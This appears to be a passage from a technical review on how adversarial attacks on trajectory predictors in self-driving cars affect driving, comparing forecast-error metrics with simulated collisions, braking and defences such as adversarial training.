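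Suppose that the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and a truck is standing 40 metres ahead. The predictor expects the truck to pull away, so the planner keeps its speed. To stop within a distance $d$ from a speed $v$, a car needs a constant deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

Every second of delay uses up 15 metres:

| When braking starts | Distance left (m) | Time to collision (s) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) |
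|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 40 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| After 1 second | 25 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| After 2 seconds | 10 | 0.7 | 11.3 |

With a one-second delay, the ego vehicle has to brake firmly rather than moderately, and with a two-second delay it can't stop in time. Ordinary tyres can't slow a car much faster than about 9.8 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity. Even braking at that limit after two seconds, the ego vehicle would hit the truck at about 19 km/h. If the truck had been 80 metres away, the same delay would have left 50 metres, and braking at a gentle 2.3 m/s² would have been enough. The forecast error and the delay are the same in both cases, but the ego vehicle has room to stop only when the truck is farther away.

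Schumann and colleagues tested an attack on left-turning cars in a driving simulator, at a point when the oncoming ego vehicle could barely stop before the intersection. The attacker tried to make the turning car collide with the ego vehicle while the forecast still showed a safe turn. When the attacker altered the cars' acceleration and steering, about 72 per cent of their paths led to a collision, but only about 2 per cent of the forecast paths did. The average displacement error (ADE) was between 0.105 and 0.123 metres, compared with 0.115 without an attack.

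This ADE is so low partly because it measures the distance from the forecast to the original, safe turn, which the altered car no longer makes. The distance to the colliding path must be larger but may still be small, because the attack could change the car's acceleration by at most 2 m/s². That moves a car about 1.4 metres over the 1.2-second forecast, though changes in steering could add to this. The 72 per cent is also not a crash rate for a working self-driving car, because the ego vehicle in these recordings keeps a constant speed and has no planner that could brake.

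### Outcomes that count as harm

Studies also define collisions differently. Schumann and colleagues count one when the outlines of two vehicles overlap. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) counts any moment when the gap is under 1 metre, because one of its planners rarely caused real collisions. Its safety score is the share of time spent that close, so a long near miss can affect the score more than a brief crash.

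Time to collision captures near misses at higher speeds, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) uses thresholds from 1 to 4 seconds. In the truck example, the situation is critical from the start with a 4-second threshold, but only after 1.7 seconds with a 1-second threshold. The same study counts moments when the deceleration needed to avoid a crash exceeds a limit between 2 and 5 m/s². Its formula divides the squared closing speed by the gap instead of twice the gap, so it gives twice the constant deceleration a car would need. A limit of 5 m/s² in that study therefore corresponds to actual braking of 2.5 m/s².

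Researchers also disagree on how strong braking must be to count as hard. Google Research's *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* sets the threshold at 3 m/s² and treats anything beyond it as an evasive manoeuvre. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) requires more than 0.6 g (5.9 m/s²). AAA Foundation's *predictors of rapid deceleration events among older drivers* covers thresholds of 0.35 g and 0.75 g (3.4 and 7.4 m/s²). Braking for the truck immediately is not hard by any of these standards. Braking after a 1-second delay is hard by Google's threshold but not by the Australian one.

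A low threshold for hard braking picks up more ordinary driving. A study of 33 drivers, *Relationship between hazard perception test scores and proportion hard braking events*, therefore tried several thresholds, on the reasoning that harder braking makes it more likely that the driver noticed a hazard late. The lower threshold may still be informative, since *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) found that road segments with more hard braking also have more police-reported crashes. That correlation is across road segments with human drivers, so it doesn't give the chance that one needless stop by a self-driving car ends in a crash.

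Other outcomes are milder or harder to count. Jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measures how rough the ride is. It stayed below 3.1 m/s³ in Ganiuly and colleagues' normal runs. Leaving the road counts as harm when the ego vehicle itself does it. Blocked progress, which may be an attacker's goal, shows up in Tran and colleagues' work as a low average speed, but an average over a whole drive can hide one long stop.

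Combining these outcomes into one score requires weights, and a poor choice can hide the difference between a crash and an uncomfortable ride. In one scene that Nakamura and colleagues describe, the ego vehicle predicted that a stopped truck would move, began a lane change and collided. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid nearby traffic. Their first version of regret, a difference in reward, scored the collision 11.4 and the swerve 11.7, which made the collision appear slightly less serious. They then measured regret as a difference in probability, based on how likely the planner would have been to choose each plan had it known the true future. On this scale, from 0 to 1, the collision scored 0.56 and the swerve 0.34.

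## Which measures of forecast error follow driving performance?

Displacement error on recorded traffic, such as ADE, is a poor guide to how well a car drives. Error measured while the ego vehicle is driving is a better guide, at least with some planners. Several groups have tested this without an attacker by connecting predictors to planners in simulation and scoring the driving. A rise in ADE on recorded traffic under attack is therefore not by itself a good reason to expect dangerous driving.

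### Static and dynamic ADE

Tran and colleagues ran eight predictors in SUMMIT, a traffic simulator with real-world maps. The simplest predicts that every road user will keep its current speed and direction. The most complex, HiVT and LaneGCN, are neural networks that use a map and the movements of surrounding traffic. The ego vehicle drove 50 scenarios with each predictor, following a 50-metre path among simulated cars, cyclists and pedestrians that reacted to it.

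They repeated this with two planners, which controlled only the ego vehicle's speed. RVO looks a short time ahead, treats each forecast as certain and picks a speed that avoids a collision. DESPOT allows for uncertainty and for other road users' reactions to the ego vehicle. The driving score averages safety (the share of time spent within 1 metre of another road user), average speed and jerk, each rescaled from 0 to 1.

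Tran and colleagues first computed each predictor's ADE on recordings from the simulator, which they call static ADE. Correlation coefficients run from −1 to 1, and a good error measure should have a correlation near −1 with the driving score, because more error should mean worse driving. Static ADE had no statistically significant correlation with the score for either planner. DESPOT tended to drive better with the less accurate predictors, though with eight predictors that could easily be chance. Tran and colleagues then computed the ADE of the forecasts made during the drives, the dynamic ADE, and found that it correlated much more strongly with the score for both planners. The learned predictors had all trained on recordings from the same simulator, so a switch from real to simulated traffic can't explain why static ADE was such a poor measure.

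The two measures differ because a forecast affects the traffic that the predictor has to forecast next. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects the car in the next lane to cut in. In a recording, this error doesn't change the ego vehicle's path, so at the next step the predictor receives the same positions as any other predictor would.

In the simulator, the false conflict makes the ego vehicle brake. A gap opens in front of it, so the neighbouring car actually moves over, and the car behind pulls out to overtake. The predictor now has to forecast two manoeuvres that are not in the recording. If it gets those wrong too, the ego vehicle may brake again or fail to brake when it should. Static ADE includes only the first mistake, while dynamic ADE includes them all. Tran and colleagues call the difference between the recorded and simulated situations the dynamics gap.

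Tran and colleagues report that static ADE's correlation with driving performance was 1.00 away from perfect for RVO and 1.65 away for DESPOT. Dynamic ADE reduced those gaps by 0.77 and 1.16. If a perfect correlation is −1, the correlations for RVO and DESPOT were about 0 and +0.65 with static ADE, and about −0.77 and −0.51 with dynamic ADE. With eight data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 to pass the usual significance test, so the dynamic ADE result for DESPOT would fail. Tran and colleagues call that correlation unsatisfactory.

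Scoring the best of several forecast paths instead of a single one closed 70% of the gap for RVO and 45% for DESPOT. These contributions overlap, so they can't be treated as separate shares of the gap. For RVO, they add up to more than the whole gap.

Computing time explains some of the remaining mismatch between forecast error and driving performance. When the simulator ran in real time, the DESPOT planner scored highest (0.753) with the constant-velocity rule, which takes a thousandth of a second per forecast. It scored lowest, about 0.53, with two predictors that search for similar past trajectories and take almost a quarter of a second. When Tran and colleagues slowed the simulator to about a thirtieth of real time, a small neural network that had trailed the constant-velocity rule by 0.11 scored slightly higher than it (0.766 against 0.761). A more accurate predictor can therefore make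 the driving worse by leaving the planner less time.

The attack results described earlier, such as a rise in ADE from 1.31 to 7.11 metres, are static errors, because the researchers compared forecasts with recorded paths. They are therefore weaker evidence about driving than the same errors from closed-loop tests would be. They are also much larger than most differences between working predictors, so a correlation across predictors may not hold for errors that size.

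Dynamic ADE isn't an easy replacement. Computing it requires a simulation in which the ego vehicle drives, and the same simulation can be used to count collisions directly. Its correlation with driving performance may also arise partly because poor driving increases forecast error, since a car that brakes erratically makes the traffic around it harder to forecast.

### Tests with other planners

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) examined differences between scenes rather than between predictors. The study used 9,059 scenes from nuScenes, three predictors (MTR, AutoBot and Wayformer) and a planner that generates paths relative to the course of the road. Across scenes, the correlation between ADE and the driving score was 0.34 with MTR, 0.37 with AutoBot and 0.40 with Wayformer, so the ego vehicle tended to score better in scenes where the forecasts were worse.

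Traffic speed may explain much of the link between larger forecast errors and higher driving scores, so the link doesn't mean that bad forecasts help. If a predictor misjudges every car's speed by 10 per cent, its forecast after three seconds is off by 4.5 metres for a car doing 15 m/s, but by only 0.6 metres for a car doing 2 m/s. The scene with faster traffic has the larger error, and the ego vehicle probably makes better progress in it, which raises the driving score. ADE had almost no correlation with unsafe driving, the safety part of the score (between −0.02 and −0.12).

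Da and colleagues propose a replacement, ED-Eva, which rewards accuracy in simple scenes and variety in dangerous ones:

$$\text{score} = P_c\, G - (1-P_c)\,\text{ADE}.$$

Here $P_c$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and $G$ measures how widely the forecast paths spread. The idea is that a planner at a busy junction needs to know everything a neighbouring car might do. ED-Eva correlated positively with the driving score for all three predictors, but the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.27, which accounts for 3 to 7 per cent of the variation between scenes. For MTR and Wayformer, neither spread nor accuracy alone correlated positively with the score. The positive result therefore depends on how the network combines them, and may reflect the type of scene more than the quality of the forecast.

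The choice of planner can matter more than the choice of predictor. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested six learned predictors, a simple extrapolation of current motion, and a perfect forecast copied from the recording. They took 50 scenes of 15 seconds each from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded driving, choosing scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user were due to reach the same point within three seconds of each other. The other road users repeated their recorded movements (log replay).

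Both planners use model predictive control. The first, MPCC, plans around the single most probable path of each road user and discards the rest. The second, RBMPCC, prepares a separate plan for different possible futures but keeps the first moments of all the plans identical, so that it can put off the choice until the other driver's intention is clearer. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene scores 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road. These are the results for some of the predictors:

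| Predictor | Best-of-six ADE while driving (m) | Collisions, MPCC | Score, MPCC | Collisions, RBMPCC | Score, RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
| Extrapolation | 1.52 (2.93 with one path) | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

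With MPCC, the ego vehicle crashed in six of the 50 scenes even when every forecast was perfect. Forecasting error can't have caused those crashes, so the cause must be the planner or the replayed road users, who never brake for the ego vehicle. Switching to RBMPCC reduced collisions for every predictor. The differences between predictors are small in number of scenes, since each scene is 2 percentage points. MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86 per cent fewer parameters, had a collision rate 6 percentage points (three scenes) lower than MTR's with RBMPCC, but 4 points (two scenes) higher with MPCC.

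With MPCC, extrapolation got the same driving score as MTR despite a much larger forecast error. With RBMPCC, the driving score stayed close to that of a perfect forecast until the error in a scene exceeded about 1.3 metres. Many attacks push the ADE well past 1.3 metres, but that figure is not a general safety limit. It was found with one planner and natural forecast errors, and it measures the error of the best of six predicted paths over six seconds.

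AutoBot did badly with MPCC because its forecasts jumped around about twice as much as MTR's from one moment to the next, which ADE hardly captures. When the most probable path keeps changing, MPCC has to keep changing its plan. Bouzidi and colleagues found that RBMPCC was less sensitive to these jumps, and Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between them and driving performance with RVO and DESPOT. An attack that makes a forecast flip repeatedly between two futures might therefore disturb a planner like MPCC without raising the ADE much, though none of these studies tested that.

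### Displacement error in the ego vehicle's own plan

A similar problem arises with planners, which researchers often score by the distance between the planned path and the path a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for end-to-end systems on two benchmarks. NAVSIM is open-loop and checks a single four-second plan against recorded traffic. Bench2Drive is closed-loop and sends the ego vehicle along 220 short routes in a simulator with traffic that reacts.

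The reported Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings) between displacement error and the closed-loop driving score is −0.36 across seven systems. Its p-value is 0.43, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong 43 per cent of the time. The published values for the seven systems give a weaker correlation of about −0.14.

NAVSIM's composite score did far better, with a correlation of 0.90 (p = 0.002) across eight systems. It does not use the distance to the human driver's path:

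$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

NC checks that the plan causes no collision, and DAC checks that it stays on the road. A plan that fails either check outright scores zero. TTC checks the time to collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route. EP had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.45 for NC, which almost every system passed at least 98 per cent of the time.

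SafeDrive had the best collision record on NAVSIM but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these eight systems leaves slow driving out of the driving score and reports it separately.

The correlations of −0.36 and 0.90 are only partly comparable because they cover different sets of systems, with only three in common, and use different versions of the closed-loop score. They also concern errors in the ego vehicle's own planned path, so they apply to forecasts of other road users only by analogy. The analogy suggests that it is better to check what an error leads to, such as a collision or a blocked route, than to measure how large it is. Planning-aware metrics try to capture these consequences for forecast errors.

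### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Forecast error averaged over all road users can be low even when the forecasts that matter most to the ego vehicle are wrong. *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a street where a predictor correctly forecasts pedestrians on the pavement and cars that keep to their lanes, but not a pedestrian about to cross in front of the ego vehicle.

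They also showed how much a ranking can depend on which road users are scored. Waymo's forecasting competition scores only about 7 per cent of the trajectories in its dataset, chosen to be interesting. On the vehicles among these, the neural network MotionCNN had a best-of-six ADE of 1.48 metres, against 3.89 for a constant-velocity rule. On the remaining vehicles, the rule did better, with 0.64 metres against 0.81 for MotionCNN, partly because MotionCNN had trained only on the competition's trajectories.

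Ivanovic and Pavone keep the average but give more weight to road users that influence the plan. Let $J$ be the planning cost, as before, and $\hat{s}_a$ the forecast for road user $a$. The gradient of $J$ with respect to $\hat{s}_a$ measures how steeply the cost changes if that forecast moves slightly. With $g_a$ for its magnitude and $N$ road users, one version of their planning-informed ADE is

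$$\text{piADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N}\left(1+\frac{g_a}{\sum_{b} g_b}\right)\text{ADE}_a .$$

Suppose the car just ahead in the next lane has a gradient of 0.9, and a car far off on a side road has a gradient of 0.1. Their weights are then 1.9 and 1.1:

| | Error for the near car (m) | Error for the far car (m) | Plain ADE (m) | Planning-informed ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.0 | (1.9 × 1 + 1.1 × 3) / 2 = 2.6 |
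| Forecast 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | (1.9 × 3 + 1.1 × 1) / 2 = 3.4 |
| Forecast 3 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 | (1.9 × 0 + 1.1 × 6) / 2 = 3.3 |

The first two forecasts have the same plain ADE but different weighted ADEs. The third forecast is perfect for the near car and has a large error only for a car that the ego vehicle will never meet, yet it scores almost as badly as the second. Because the weight never falls below 1, an attacker could still raise the planning-informed ADE by worsening forecasts that don't matter.

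In another version, an error gets extra weight only if the cost is more sensitive to the forecast than to the true path. In the earlier head-on example, the sensitivity is 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path and 0.57 for the true path, so that forecast gets a weight of 1 + (0.90 − 0.57) = 1.33. The forecast that veered away gets a weight of 1. By these numbers, the resulting error is 33 per cent higher for the first forecast, though Ivanovic and Pavone describe it as 25 per cent higher.

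The paper prefers the cost function to the output of one particular planner because any planner could minimise it. The function's weights are learned from human driving, by searching for the cost that best explains the paths drivers chose. On nuScenes, minimising the learned cost produced paths whose largest deviation from the human path averaged about 0.6 to 0.7 metres per scene. The learned cost weighted closeness to a road user's current position about 49 times as heavily as closeness to its forecast positions, so forecasts had little influence on it.

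Ivanovic and Pavone did not test whether their weighted error follows closed-loop driving better than plain ADE. Tran and colleagues came closer to such a test when they measured error only for road users that might affect the ego vehicle's plan. This improved the correlation with driving performance by 0.17 for RVO and 0.20 for DESPOT, much less than switching to dynamic ADE did. A planning-aware metric is still static if it is computed on recordings.

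### Gradients and large errors

A gradient describes only what a very small change in the forecast would do, whereas attacks try to cause large ones. Take a bell-shaped penalty of the kind that Ivanovic and Pavone use, with a width of 2 metres. At a distance of $d$ metres between the ego vehicle and the other car, the penalty and the size of its slope are

$$\varphi(d) = e^{-d^2/8}, \qquad |\varphi'(d)| = \frac{d}{4}\,e^{-d^2/8}.$$

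If the other car's true path stays 6 metres away, the slope of the penalty is only 0.017 per metre. Going by that slope, a forecast that wrongly brings the car 5 metres closer should raise the penalty by about 0.08, but the penalty actually rises from 0.01 to 0.88.

Computing the slope at the forecast position instead has a different problem, because a bell curve is flat at the top. The slope is 0.30 for a forecast 2 metres from the ego vehicle, but only 0.05 for a forecast 0.2 metres away, practically a direct hit. The metric would give the more alarming forecast a sixth of the sensitivity.

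Slopes also don't reflect decision thresholds like the one in the yielding rule described earlier. A smooth cost function has nearly the same slope just below the threshold as just above it, although only an error above the threshold makes the ego vehicle brake.

### Comparing the plans themselves

Running a planner on both the true and the estimated inputs avoids the problem with slopes. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, did this for object detection, which locates road users but doesn't forecast them. Their planner is a neural network trained on nuScenes. It divides the area around the ego vehicle into small squares and gives the probability that the ego vehicle will be in each square at each moment of the next few seconds. With $o^*$ for the true objects, $\hat{o}$ for the detected ones and $x_{t+\Delta}$ for the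 ego vehicle's position $\Delta$ seconds ahead, the planning KL-divergence is

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid \hat{o})\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The measure is zero if both inputs lead to the same plan. Scoring a predictor the same way would mean comparing the plan made from its forecasts with the plan made from the true futures of other road users.

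Suppose the planner only chooses between driving on and braking. With the true inputs, it gives driving on a probability of 90 per cent. If an error about a parked car changes this to 88 per cent, the divergence is 0.002. If a false conflict changes it to 20 per cent, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.2}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.8}\approx 1.15 .$$

If a car really is cutting in, the planner should brake with a probability of, say, 90 per cent. Suppose a missed conflict reduces this to 20 per cent. The divergence is again 1.15. PKL measures how much the plan changes, not how much harm follows, so a needless stop and a failure to brake for a real car can get the same score. The regret $R$ defined earlier separates them if its cost function penalises a collision heavily enough.

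Philion and colleagues asked people recruited online which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 79 per cent of 730 responses, people agreed with PKL rather than with nuScenes' standard detection score. The researchers had picked scenes in which the two measures disagreed, so this figure doesn't measure how often PKL identifies danger in general. Some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

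Later tests of PKL show that it responds to context. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), the MEGVII detector had nearly the same average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, when the ego vehicle was standing still (0.49) as when it was moving slowly (0.51). Its PKL was 0.13 when the vehicle was still and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, which makes sense because a stationary car has less to get wrong. The paper also points out that Philion and colleagues' planner isn't given the ego vehicle's route, so it may not be able to determine whether to turn left or right at a junction. A change in its plan there may have little to do with what a real car would do.

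PKL also needs a planner that outputs probabilities. If a planner always returns a single path, the divergence is zero when the two paths agree and infinite when they differ. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids such divergences because they assume some randomness in the controller or the data, which isn't always there.

An input error can also bring a planner close to changing its decision. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes scenes in which falsely detected objects greatly changed the planning cost while the resulting plan, and therefore PKL, hardly changed. It treats these as serious errors that PKL misses. The ego vehicle would have driven almost the same way, so these scenes are not evidence of harm. They are still useful for studying attacks, because a slightly larger error might have changed the plan.

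Ivanovic and Pavone object to PKL mainly because it depends on one planner. A bad score may result from a weakness in that planner, and a better one might handle the same errors. But a measure that ignores the planner can't be right for every car either, because the ranking of predictors can change with the planner. In Bouzidi and colleagues' results, MPCC drove better with simple extrapolation than with AutoBot (0.697 against 0.585), while RBMPCC drove better with AutoBot (0.790 against 0.748). Estimating the effect of an attack on a particular car therefore requires that car's planner, or something close to it.

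### Planning-weighted error under attack

Cao and colleagues applied Ivanovic and Pavone's planning-aware weighting to the forecasts they attacked. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack raised the average displacement error from 1.83 to 3.39 metres (85 per cent) and the weighted error from 1.38 to 2.05 (49 per cent). Overall, they report increases of more than 50 per cent on general measures and 37 per cent on planning-aware ones.

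The smaller rise in weighted error suggests that much of the added error fell where the planner's cost was not very sensitive to it. This is plausible because the attack was designed to increase forecast error, and the forecasts that are easiest to spoil may not be the ones the ego vehicle depends on. The weighted error still rose substantially, by 49 per cent, so the attack also affected some relevant forecasts.

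The weighted values are lower than the plain ones both before and after the attack. The formula in the two-vehicle example can't produce this for the same forecasts, because its weights are always at least 1. Cao and colleagues must have scaled the weights differently or averaged over different road users, so the percentages are more comparable than the values in metres.

The 49 per cent may also understate the attack's effect on the planner. If an attacked forecast puts another car directly in front of the ego vehicle, the flat top of the penalty can reduce the forecast's weight just when the false conflict is most severe. Neither percentage is a collision rate, and a weighted ADE of 2.05 doesn't show whether the ego vehicle would brake, swerve or carry on. To find that out, Cao and colleagues had to have a planner drive using the attacked forecasts.

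## What happens in simulation when a planner receives an attacked forecast?

Cao and colleagues gave two planners forecasts attacked with their method, AdvDO. The ego vehicle collided in 7 to 26 of 150 simulated scenes, depending on the planner and on whether it could replan. They don't report how many collisions occurred in the same scenes without an attack, so it is unclear how many the attack caused. Other simulations have produced hard braking, a late response to a real lane change and a sudden stop, but the researchers had picked each scene.

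### Three selected cases and a test with Apollo

Zhang and colleagues describe three cases, all using the predictor GRIP++ and city traffic from Apolloscape. In each case, the attacker tries to distort six consecutive forecasts over three seconds.

In the fake lane change, the attacker's car drives alongside the ego vehicle and stays in its own lane. The forecast is normally 0.18 metres off to the side. When the attacker alters the car's path by up to half a metre, the average sideways deviation rises to 1.27 metres, and the first three forecasts cross the ego vehicle's path. To stop behind the crossing point, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. A real car given this plan would brake as hard as it could and still overshoot. The overshoot would do no harm, because the attacker's car stays in its lane, but the car behind would have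 to react to an emergency stop.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained the predictor with their defences, which add randomly altered trajectories to the training data and smooth each trajectory by averaging neighbouring positions. The deviation fell by 28 per cent, to 0.91 metres, and the required braking halved to 6 m/s². At a given speed, halving the deceleration doubles the stopping distance, so the forecast still showed a lane change, but it crossed the ego vehicle's path further ahead. Braking at 6 m/s² is still hard, even by the Australian threshold of 5.9 m/s².

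In another case, the attack hides a real lane change. The attacker's car moves into the ego lane, but the attacked forecasts show it going straight, and they first cross the ego vehicle's path 2.5 seconds later than the normal forecasts do. At 15 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 37.5 metres in that time. The defences didn't help because the attacker's path was already smooth and looked natural. The delay may overstate the danger for some cars, because the sensors still show the attacker's car moving sideways, and a planner that also reacts to current positions could respond before the forecast changes.

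In the fake slowdown, the attacker's car is about 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and moves at a nearly constant speed. The attack makes its speed fluctuate, and one of the forecasts is half as long as it should be, as if the car were braking. The planning logic then slows the ego vehicle. Zhang and colleagues don't report how quickly it slows, and they expect anything from a drop in speed to a collision, depending on the gap. Smoothing worked here because it evened out the fluctuations.

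The size of the error is a poor guide to the danger, even among these three cases. The fake slowdown has the largest average deviation, 2.99 metres, but may only slow the ego vehicle down. The hidden lane change has the smallest, 1.22 metres, well under the half-lane threshold above which Zhang and colleagues consider an effect on driving likely.

Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a fake lane change against Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, a driving simulator. Apollo's own predictor, a recurrent neural network that takes in two seconds of positions at ten per second, forecast a lane change that never came, and the Apollo car braked. This is better evidence than a deceleration calculated from a planning rule, because the complete driving software was running. It also suggests that an attack can keep working on Apollo's faster stream of positions for long enough to affect the car's driving. But they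 tested only one scene, don't report how hard or how long the car braked, and report no collision.

All of these scenes were chosen to illustrate what an attack can do, so they don't show how often attacks cause hard braking or collisions.

### Collisions and off-road driving in 150 scenes

Cao and colleagues come closer to reporting a rate. They describe their 150 test scenes as a subset of the nuScenes validation scenes, although the full set has only 150. In the closed-loop runs, the ego vehicle replanned every half second, so the attacker had to mislead six forecasts in a row.

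| Outcome under attack, out of 150 scenes | Rule-based planner, open-loop | Rule-based planner, closed-loop | Model predictive control, open-loop | Model predictive control, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 26 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
| Ego vehicle left the road | – | – | 43 | 23 |

The rule-based planner has no off-road count because it never leaves its lane. Cao and colleagues attribute its higher number of collisions to the same restriction, which prevents it from swerving around an oncoming car. With model predictive control, a false conflict in the forecast can push the ego vehicle off the road.

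The ego vehicle had far fewer collisions with model predictive control than with the rule-based planner, but more failures overall if leaving the road also counts as a failure. In the open-loop runs, it failed in 43 to 53 scenes with model predictive control, depending on how many scenes had both kinds of failure, compared with 26 with the rule-based planner. With replanning, it failed in 23 to 30 scenes, compared with 12. Running onto an empty verge may be far less serious than hitting an oncoming car, and the counts don't include how fast the ego vehicle was going or how far it went.

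Replanning cut the rule-based planner's collisions by more than half and its off-road events by nearly half. With model predictive control, collisions fell from 10 to 7, a difference of only three scenes that could be chance. Replanning should help because a plan based on a bad forecast lasts half a second instead of six, and because each new plan starts from the positions the sensors have just measured, which this attack doesn't falsify.

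The other reason is that the attacker has to spoil six forecasts with one altered path instead of just one forecast, which Zhang and colleagues found reduces the error in each forecast. Cao and colleagues changed the planning and the attack together, so their table doesn't separate the benefit of replanning from the weakness of a sustained attack. A test in which the planner replans but the attacker spoils only the initial forecast would help to separate them.

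Replanning may help less when a learned model chooses the ego vehicle's path. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compares models trained on recordings with models trained on the results of their own driving. The two kinds did about equally well with a single six-second plan, but at the highest replanning rate, the models trained on their own driving had fewer collisions than the others, by 22 per cent on nuScenes, 35 per cent on DeepScenario and 17 per cent on Argoverse 2. A model trained only on recordings has seen only the situations that human drivers got into. Each replan can start slightly further from those situations, so the model's errors build up. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports similar gains at high replanning rates, of up to 27 per cent on nuScenes and 79.5 per cent in dense DeepScenario traffic. Neither study involves an attacker.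 Cao and colleagues' planners are not learned models of this kind, so the drop in collisions they found may not carry over to end-to-end systems.

### A planned stop from 63 km/h

Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, tested a different kind of attack, one that changes the data the predictor receives while the other car drives normally. Their scene comes from nuScenes and has two cars. The ego vehicle follows a human-driven car, forecasts its movements with Trajectron++ and plans its own positions $s_t$ by solving

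$$\min_{s}\sum_{t}\lVert s_{\text{goal}}-s_t\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert \hat{s}_t-s_t\rVert_2>15,\quad |s_{t+1}-s_t|\le 16.5 ,$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the forecast position of the car in front and the second limit applies to each coordinate separately. The plan must also stay on the road. In words, the ego vehicle heads for its goal as fast as the step limit allows but keeps more than 15 metres from where it expects the other car to be.

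With normal data, the plan continued down the road. Setting the latest recorded velocity of the car in front to zero produced a plan that kept the ego vehicle at the same point for all five planned positions. This one number has a large effect because Trajectron++ calculates its forecast forward from the latest state. Altering the map image had almost the same result, with the planned ego vehicle standing still until the last step. The altered image raised the ADE from 1.97 to 26.52 metres and bunched the forecast positions together. In both cases, the ego vehicle had been travelling at about 17.6 m/s (63 km/h).

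A real car could not stop as abruptly as the plan requires. The planner limits how far the ego vehicle can move between successive positions but does not limit braking, so the planned speed can drop to zero instantly. Even braking at 9.8 m/s², a car would need about 1.8 seconds and 16 metres to stop. A real controller would presumably turn this plan into an emergency stop. Gibson and colleagues point out that a vehicle behind could then hit the car, but they did not simulate a following vehicle. They also ran the planner only once, so the plan was never updated.

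The map attack in this test was also large. It used a size of 20, when values in the map image normally span a range of about 1. Elsewhere in the paper, changes of 0.025 to each value are enough to raise forecast error, and the researchers call these undetectable. The sudden stop therefore doesn't show that an undetectable change to the map would affect driving the same way. Setting a velocity to zero doesn't need a large change to an image, but an attacker can't do it by driving and would have to interfere with the sensors or with data sent between vehicles.

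### Driving after adversarial training

*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports the most favourable driving result for a defence. The defence was adversarial training, in which each training step computes an attack on the current predictor and then adjusts the predictor to forecast correctly despite it. With alterations of up to 1 metre, this reduced AgentFormer's ADE under attack from 8.57 to 2.86 metres. Its ADE without an attack rose slightly, from 1.86 to 1.95 metres.

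They connected both versions to a model predictive control planner and attacked a series of forecasts while the planner kept replanning. The ordinary predictor led to 10 collisions under attack, and the adversarially trained one avoided all of them. They also show a scene in which a predictor with Zhang and colleagues' training-time defences still led to a collision. Those defences had reduced the ADE under attack only to 6.62 metres.

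The fall from 10 crashes to 0 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison includes only scenes in which the ordinary predictor had already led to a crash. A second predictor can only do better or equally badly in those scenes. If two equally dangerous predictors each led to a crash in 10 of 150 scenes, chosen at random, the second would avoid all 10 of the first one's crashes about half the time. Real crashes are less random, since some scenes are difficult for any predictor, so the result is still some evidence that retraining helps. A fair test would run both predictors in every scene and also count the crashes that only the retrained predictor causes.

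The attack may have been unrealistically strong too. Its definition limits how far each position moves but not acceleration or steering, so some of the altered paths might be impossible to drive. When Cao, Xu and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' extra limits, the ordinary predictor's ADE under attack fell from 8.57 metres to 3.34. They don't give collision counts for the weaker attack.

In the paper's opening example, the attacker's driving causes the predictor to mispredict another car that is turning right. The ego vehicle speeds up instead of slowing down and hits that car. An attacker could cause a crash this way without being in it, but the effect on other cars' forecasts seems to be small on average. In the AdvDO experiments, AgentFormer's ADE for the other vehicles was 2.03 metres under attack, compared with 1.83 metres normally.

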